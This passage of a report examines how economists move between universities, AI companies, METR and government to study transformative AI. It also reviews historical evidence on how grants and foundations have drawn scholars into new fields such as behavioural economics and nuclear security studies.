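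Tom Cunningham left the academic track much earlier. METR's page *Tom Cunningham* lists a PhD from the London School of Economics and an assistant professorship in Stockholm, followed by jobs at Facebook, Twitter and OpenAI, where he helped write a study of how people use ChatGPT. At METR he measures what AI systems can do and models how AI might speed up its own development. Few economics departments would hire an assistant professor for that work, although it bears on the question his colleague Becker ranks first.

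People also move in the other direction. One researcher left METR for OpenAI after less than two years because they thought a model of self-improving AI would be easier to build there, but still recommended METR to most engineers who had no specific reason to join a company.

Think tanks and government hire economists straight from the PhD. The Federal Reserve Board hired 14 of the 125 new economists whom Kamal and colleagues classed as tenure-track, twice as many as any university, and RAND hired four. Most of these jobs are not in AI, but an economist at a central bank may get a chance to work on it. The Federal Reserve, for example, has set up an AI task force that includes Jones.

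### Pay, publication and the way back

The table compares the main employers. The entries for pay and security describe what is usual, and individual contracts differ.

| Employer | Pay | Freedom to publish | Data | Security | Return to a university |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University, tenure track | $130,650 for nine months in economics | Full | What the scholar can collect or negotiate | Six or seven years, then tenure or dismissal | Already there |
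| AI company | Higher, sometimes with shares | The company decides | Its own users and its own research | Little | Easy for professors on leave, hard for others |
| METR and similar non-profits | No shares | Wide, apart from confidential material | Tests of AI systems | Depends on donors | Possible with journal articles |
| Think tank | Varies widely | Wide, but for policy readers | Mostly public | Often a fixed term | Possible with journal articles |
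| Government | Fixed scales | With permission | Tax and employment records | Good in permanent posts | Depends on what it publishes |

Academic salaries look lower than they are because they cover nine months. At the same monthly rate, a salary of $130,650 comes to $174,200 for a full year, and the average at leading departments, $162,167, comes to about $216,000. Tiku reports that AI companies still offer better pay and sometimes stock options, which could be worth more than the salary if the company's value keeps rising. Stock options also give an economist a personal stake in what investors think of AI. This conflict of interest is harder to manage than one created by a research grant because it may last long after the job ends.

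Freedom to publish is the main thing scholars give up when they leave the university for a company. Brad Carson, who chairs a political group backed by Anthropic, told Tiku that former academics had sent him policy papers their new employers would not let them publish. He named no companies, so nobody can check the claim. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, gave "more freedom to publish" as one reason for leaving. Reporting lines also matter. OpenAI's economists report to the executive in charge of its lobbying, according to DigiconAsia. An economist considering a job offer may want to ask who approves papers and whether that person also deals with legislators.

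AI companies' data may be less valuable than recruits expect. Pamela Mishkin, who led OpenAI's economic research for a time and left in May 2026, told Tiku that researchers cannot tell from records of ChatGPT conversations whether an outsourced worker is about to lose her job to an AI agent. They would have to watch the worker's employer reorganise the work. A university economist with good contacts at one insurance company might therefore learn more about job losses than an economist at OpenAI. The real advantage of working inside an AI company is being able to see how much AI is speeding up the company's own research.

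The chance of returning to academia depends mostly on when somebody leaves. A professor on leave keeps her post, but a new PhD who joins a company for three years will then compete with people who spent those years writing journal articles. Most economists would mind this disadvantage, because 94 per cent of recent candidates in a poll that Brunet cites were at least somewhat interested in becoming assistant professors.

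### Whether the moves weaken university research

TAI has so few specialists that losing three professors matters, though the same loss would hardly matter in labour economics. Suppose ten professors in departments with doctoral programmes are willing and able to supervise dissertations on TAI. If three go on leave, students lose 30 per cent of the available supervisors, and editors lose three of the referees who know the subject best. Leave does not create a vacancy for a younger scholar, because the department keeps the professor's post for her return and usually hires someone temporary to teach her courses. If she resigns instead, a department under a hiring freeze may not replace her.

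The public also loses out when these experts join companies. Molly Kinder, who runs an organisation that studies AI and work, told Tiku there is no "endless bench" of trusted experts who can speak freely. But she does not see the moves as a pure loss, because she expects the new recruits to press their companies to release more data.

Stephen Casper, a professor at Harvard's Kennedy School, worries that the prospect of company jobs influences researchers who are still at universities. Speaking at MIT, where he used to work, he told Tiku that most researchers on his floor had some idea of a future job at Anthropic, and he thinks this narrows what they study and recommend. He has promised never to work for a large technology company. His evidence is an impression of one building, but an assistant professor who hopes for a company salary if she fails to get tenure does have a reason to soften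 her criticism of AI companies.

Independence from AI companies matters more for political scientists than for economists. A growth theorist can ask much the same questions at Anthropic as at Stanford, but someone who studies whether AI companies have too much influence over governments would find it very awkward to do so as an employee of one. Research on that subject also requires people who are willing to embarrass the companies.

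A good argument on the other side is that company jobs make it less risky for a student to choose TAI. Suppose she values an academic job at 100 and an ordinary job outside academia at 50. With a safe dissertation, she has a 30 per cent chance of the academic job, so her expected value is 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 50 = 65. A dissertation on TAI lowers that chance to 20 per cent and her expected value to 60. But if it also qualifies her for a job at an AI company or METR that she values at 80, her expected value rises to 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 80 = 84. She would choose TAI as long as she valued that job at more than about 56, only slightly more than the ordinary one.

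Company hiring can therefore draw students into the subject while taking away the people who would teach them. The loss of teachers is already visible. Drawing in students depends on companies hiring a fair number of new PhDs, and the recruits who have attracted attention so far are mostly professors.

Cunningham's career suggests that knowledge gained at an AI company can be used elsewhere. He learned how such a company uses and presents economic research, then took that experience to a non-profit, where he writes publicly about how fast AI is improving. Universities would also benefit if professors came back and taught what they had learned, as far as their contracts allowed. Universities often limit unpaid leave to a year or two, so Imas, Jones and Korinek may have to decide by 2028 whether to return.

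## What has drawn scholars into new fields before

Korinek switched to AI in 2015, before anyone was offering economists much money to do so. Careers like his cannot show whether grants and jobs attract people who would not have come anyway. The best evidence comes from American medical research, because the National Institutes of Health (NIH) keeps records of the applicants it rejects as well as those it funds. The social sciences have no evidence as good, but foundations have spent decades building up at least two fields, behavioural economics and security studies, and the results are fairly well documented.

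### What it costs to change a scientist's subject

The NIH usually lets scientists propose their own projects, but it also sets money aside for calls on narrow topics, such as brain tumours in children. In *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, Myers (2019) studied such calls, each worth roughly $2 million to $3 million. He compared applicants who submitted equally good proposals but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the topic of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years.

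Myers also looked at who applied. He used the money on offer and the distance between each scientist's earlier papers and the topic to infer what it would take for them to shift their research. Scientists would have to expect about $4 million to change their research by 30 per cent, a shift that is common in the data. None of the NIH's common grants provides that much. Money mattered much less than closeness to earlier work. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1 per cent for similarity to a call had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

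These moves are small compared with a move into TAI research. Myers's *The Elasticity of Science* gives the example of an economist who has just published on the advantages of scale in drug discovery. A close next project would be another paper on size in pharmaceutical research. A typical one would still be about the drug industry, but would look at how experience and alliances help companies. If she responded to funding like an NIH applicant, it would take a fourfold increase in expected funding to make her choose the second project. Expected funding is the size of a grant times the chance of winning it, so an example of such an increase is going from a 10 per cent chance of $200,000 to a 40 per cent chance.

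These prices are probably far too high for economists. A biologist who changes subject may have to replace equipment, and a single piece often costs more than $100,000. A theorist mainly needs time. A full year of retraining would cost about $226,000 in salary and benefits at the average starting pay for assistant professors, or 6 per cent of Myers's $4 million. But a funder cannot delay her tenure vote by a year or make her colleagues value the new work.

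The importance of closeness to a scholar's earlier work should carry over better to economists and political scientists. If so, growth theorists and scholars of deterrence or coups should be the cheapest established scholars to recruit. Doctoral students may be cheaper still because they have no earlier papers to leave behind, though Myers's data cover only scientists who had already published.

In the published version of the study, Myers (2020) found that more productive scientists pursued the targeted grants, which may more than make up for the extra cost. He knew of no major agency that offered grants just to let scientists change focus; funders also expected papers.

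### Long grants, early grants and gaps in funding

In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) studied whether scientists do bolder work when a funder supports the person rather than a project. They compared 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private charity, appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 who had won early-career prizes and relied on the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The institute supports scientists for five years at a time, tolerates a slow start and lets them change direction, while NIH project grants are typically shorter.

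The researchers weighted the two groups to make them similar and compared output before and after the appointments. The institute's scientists published 39 per cent more articles than they otherwise would have, and 96 per cent more articles in the most-cited 1 per cent. They also took up more new topics and had more flops. The science blog Nintil says the effect may be too good to be true, and doubts that the model would work outside a narrow elite. The institute tries to pick people who are about to do something remarkable, and weighting by past achievements cannot fully correct for that.

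Long grants may do less for people without tenure. In a survey that offered American professors hypothetical grants of random size and length, longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks but had no such effect on untenured professors. The survey measured stated intentions rather than behaviour, but the explanation fits economics and political science as well as biology, since an assistant professor who faces a tenure vote in her sixth year has to publish by then however long her grant lasts.

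Ordinary project grants have surprisingly small effects on research output. Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity*, studied all applications for the NIH's standard research grant from 1980 to 2000. The NIH funds proposals roughly in the order of reviewers' scores until the money runs out, so applicants just above the funding cutoff closely resemble those just below it. A grant of about $1.7 million led to only one extra publication over the next five years, an increase of 7 per cent. One likely reason is that good scientists who were turned down found money elsewhere.

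The same two economists ran a similar comparison for the NIH's postdoctoral fellowships. Winners again published about one extra paper in five years, but this early in a career that was a 20 per cent increase, and a fellowship costs a small fraction of $1.7 million. This is a good argument for funding researchers early. Neither study measured whether the money changed anyone's subject. It is also hard to say whether grants would do more or less for TAI research than for biomedical research. Each award matters more to a theorist because she has few other funders to try if she is turned down, but unlike most biologists, she can write the paper without a grant.

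Interruptions in funding do the most damage to junior staff. Tham (2020) studied laboratories whose NIH renewals came late. In the two years around the delay, these laboratories cut monthly spending by more than 20 per cent on average, and by more than 90 per cent in the worst month. Most of the cuts were in payments to employees. A later paper, discussed in the Good Science Project's *The Value of Stability in Scientific Funding*, followed employees after delays of 30 days or more. Those in laboratories with a single grant were about 40 per cent more likely than their peers to no longer be working in the United States.

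Such a funding gap would barely affect professors of economics, because the university pays their salaries. Postdocs at a TAI centre are as exposed as laboratory staff. A centre with one donor is like a laboratory with one grant, and Tham found that having other grants reduced the harm from a gap.

Funders also have to decide how much overhead to pay. *Indirect costs and scientific impact at NIMH* (2025) examined 5,143 mental health research grants worth $9.85 billion, with an average overhead rate of 47.9 per cent. Each extra 10 percentage points of overhead was associated with 0.3 more publications per grant, so the gap between a foundation's 15 per cent and a federal 50 per cent would correspond to about one paper. But universities with high rates may also have better laboratories and stronger applicants, so the overhead itself may contribute little. It would presumably contribute even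 less for a theorist who needs only an office.

There is less evidence on how panels should choose proposals. IFP, an American think tank, recommends experiments with "golden tickets", which let a single reviewer advance a proposal over the others' objections. If each of five reviewers independently has a 20 per cent chance of liking a proposal on TAI, there is a 6 per cent chance that a majority will like it and a 67 per cent chance that at least one reviewer will. Golden tickets would let many more unusual proposals through, including bad ones.

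### Who enters when a leading scientist dies

Some scholars stay out of a subject for reasons that have little to do with money. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They grouped articles into subfields by topic and compared each subfield that had lost an eminent scientist with similar ones whose eminent scientists were still alive.

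After a star scientist died, the star's former co-authors published 20.7 per cent fewer articles in the subfield, and everybody else published 8.6 per cent more. Co-authors had accounted for only about 11 per cent of articles, so total output rose by about 5 per cent, though that last estimate is imprecise. The newcomers came mostly from other fields, drew on different literature, and wrote articles that were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

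Outsiders seem to have stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge the stars, not because the stars blocked them by controlling grants or journals. However, outsiders entered less often where the star's close collaborators still had a say over funding or publication, or formed a tight-knit group.

Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying these results to sciences with a different structure, which TAI research certainly has. The biologists who moved in were working on neighbouring problems and already thought the subject mattered, whereas many of the economists whose work is closest to TAI do not think it matters. The departure of three professors for Google and Anthropic is also unlikely to open up the subject in the same way, since all three can still publish and may come back. Their co-authors could still suffer much as the dead scientists' collaborators did.

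The finding about deterrence is more useful. A young economist may avoid contradicting a famous sceptic such as Acemoglu, even if Acemoglu would welcome the paper. A young sceptic may also avoid contradicting the director of their own centre, if the director expects TAI soon. A funder who looks only for editors and referees blocking new work will miss this kind of deterrence.

### Behavioural economics, from 1984

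Behavioural economics uses psychology to explain why people depart from the rational choices of standard theory. It is now an ordinary part of economics, but in the 1980s many economists thought it was a joke. Eric Wanner, a psychologist who ran programmes at the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, started funding it there. He became president of the Russell Sage Foundation in 1986 (AAPSS, *About Eric Wanner*) and continued to fund the field for more than twenty years.

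Wanner began by asking the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky how to bring psychology into economics. Kahneman later recalled telling him that nobody could honestly spend a lot of money on this, but that it might help to support the few economists who were already willing to listen. One of the first grants paid for the economist Richard Thaler to spend the 1984–85 academic year with Kahneman in Vancouver. Kahneman, Thaler and the economist Jack Knetsch ran telephone surveys about fairness. In one, 82 per cent of respondents thought it unfair for a shop to raise the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a snowstorm, although standard economic theory implies that the shop should.

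Some economists were hostile to the new field. In an interview published by the Russell Sage Foundation, Wanner recalled a mid-1980s conference at the University of Chicago where finance economists presented papers that were "basically just efforts to ridicule behavioral finance". The foundations continued their support, and in 1992 Russell Sage set up the Behavioral Economics Roundtable, a working group of about ten well-known scholars including Kahneman, Thaler and Akerlof, and let them decide how to spend a modest budget.

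The group spent much of it on students. From 1994 it ran a two-week summer institute where about thirty doctoral students and recent graduates learned the subject from its founders. The Russell Sage Foundation also offered them small grants, which for years were limited to $7,500, enough to pay 500 people $15 each to take part in an experiment. Even awards to senior scholars could be small. After a meeting in November 2008, the foundation gave Sendhil Mullainathan of Harvard $26,055 to convene a committee on using the new ideas in federal policy, according to its *Behavioral Economics and Federal Government Policy*.

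It is unclear how much the programme's funding helped behavioural economics grow. In *A Sense of Mission*, a history of the programme from 1984 to 1992, Heukelom (2012) calls its resources "relatively modest" and argues that its main contribution was to give Kahneman, Tversky, Thaler and their associates a shared purpose. CASBS, a Stanford research centre where Kahneman was a fellow in the 1970s, credits Russell Sage with propelling the field forward. But there is no comparison group to show what would have happened without the programme. Kahneman and Tversky had published their best-known theory in *Econometrica* in 1979, five years before it started, and might have won over economists anyway.

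Herbert Simon, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1978, offers a rough comparison. He had also tried, earlier, to base economics on how people actually decide, but he and his followers opposed mainstream theory more openly, and their work stayed marginal despite his great reputation. Thaler's generation kept most of the standard tools and changed one assumption at a time, which made their papers easier for ordinary referees to judge. The foundations probably sped up their acceptance, above all by training students, but the people they backed had an approach that already suited the profession.

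A TAI funder could cheaply copy most of what Wanner did. Travel and board for thirty students at $5,000 each would cost $150,000, less than one large foundation grant for a study of current AI. A working group of respected economists would also protect its junior members, much as people who sign a statement together protect each other in the threshold model.

A funder cannot give research on transformative AI the easily tested evidence that behavioural economics had. A sceptic who doubted the snow-shovel result could repeat the survey in a week, and if the result held up, he had to explain it. Nobody can do the same for wages in an economy run by machines. The slow timetable is also a problem. Kahneman won the Nobel prize in 2002, eighteen years after the programme began, and Thaler won it in 2017. Even then, the NOMIS Foundation's *Attentional and Perceptual Foundations of Economic Behavior*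 notes, many departments gave the subject less space in core courses than its influence deserved, and macroeconomists hardly used it.

### Security studies in the nuclear age

Scholars of nuclear war also had to study something that had never happened. In the 1950s and early 1960s, the economist Thomas Schelling and others used game theory and historical analogy to work out how threats might prevent a war between two nuclear powers. Several of them worked at or with RAND, which the US Army Air Forces had started in 1946. Their work showed that economists can say useful things without data, and Schelling won a Nobel prize in economics for his part in 2005.

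By the early 1970s the people who had built the field of arms control were ageing. McGeorge Bundy, a former Harvard dean and White House adviser who ran the Ford Foundation, feared that nobody would replace them. In 1973 Ford set aside $4.5 million for research and teaching in the field, and bypassed much of its usual procedure. It gave Cornell $400,000 for five years. According to CISAC, Stanford's security centre, Ford first paid for a course there and a textbook that became the standard one, and a year later gave a five-year grant for training, research and outreach.

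Harvard did best, receiving $4 million in 1977 (more than $20 million in today's money) for a new Center for Science and International Affairs, after several smaller grants (McDonough, *$4 Million Granted To Kennedy School*). The money included a permanent endowment, so the centre no longer had to take on "job shop" contract studies (The Harvard Crimson, *A $4 Million Vote of Confidence*). The Harvard programme had funded 11 graduate and postdoctoral fellows in its first year and 21 the next, and more than 400 took part over a quarter of a century. In 1976 it also launched *International Security*, now one of the subfield's leading journals for political scientists.

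The MacArthur Foundation joined in on a larger scale in the 1980s. Over seven years its first programme director, Ruth Adams, helped give out $133 million to 655 recipients, an average of about $203,000. Some of the money went to universities to award as fellowships. In 1987 Maryland and Illinois each received a four-year grant of $800,000, according to the foundation's grant records, *University of Maryland, College Park* and *University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign*.

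The strongest evidence that this money mattered is that academic work on security shrank when the money went away. After the Cold War, Ford turned to domestic problems, and an overview from the Rockefeller Brothers Fund describes foundations pursuing new issues in regions that had just opened up to them. Security research revived when terrorism and the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq brought in new funders. But the money followed events, so some scholars would have entered and left the field without it. It is easier to credit the fellowships with drawing scholars in, because a student with three years' funding could study missiles even when few departments were hiring in the subject.

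Donors also influenced what people studied within the field. In 2015, two scholars who wanted to continue a project on abolishing nuclear weapons approached MacArthur. By their account, the staff told them to change the subject to stability with small numbers of weapons. This change was much cheaper than any in Myers's data, probably because both scholars already knew the new topic well.

Permanent funding arrangements proved less secure than they looked. In 1978 Ford gave Cornell $500,000 towards an endowment, on condition that the university add $250,000 and also contribute $30,000 a year, rising over time. At a payout of 4 per cent, the endowment would yield $30,000 a year, so Cornell's yearly contribution should have doubled the programme's secure income. A member of the programme later complained that Cornell never made this contribution, beyond providing some office space and administrative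 help, and that Ford did not enforce the agreement.

MacArthur had a similar experience after it offered in 2002 to fund the first years of new faculty posts for scientists who would work on security. Universities had to promise to keep the posts afterwards. Cornell created a new post, but many universities used the money for positions they already had. A TAI donor who wants to add a professor should ask who would hold the job without the gift. MacArthur has since decided to leave the nuclear field, and one of its last grants to Princeton's programme is partly meant to give the programme time to find other funders (MacArthur Foundation).

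Nuclear strategy was easier to establish as a field than TAI research. The weapons existed, so referees could not dismiss the premise as science fiction, and the Pentagon wanted the research enough to fund much of it and hire the researchers. Governments are starting to want advice on AI, as Britain's new institute shows, but few employ anyone to plan for TAI itself. Nuclear strategy also had decades to grow. Harvard's 400 fellows in 25 years average 16 a year. A TAI centre that opened in 2027 and kept that pace would have trained 160 people by 2037, and most of the later ones would still be looking for permanent jobs.
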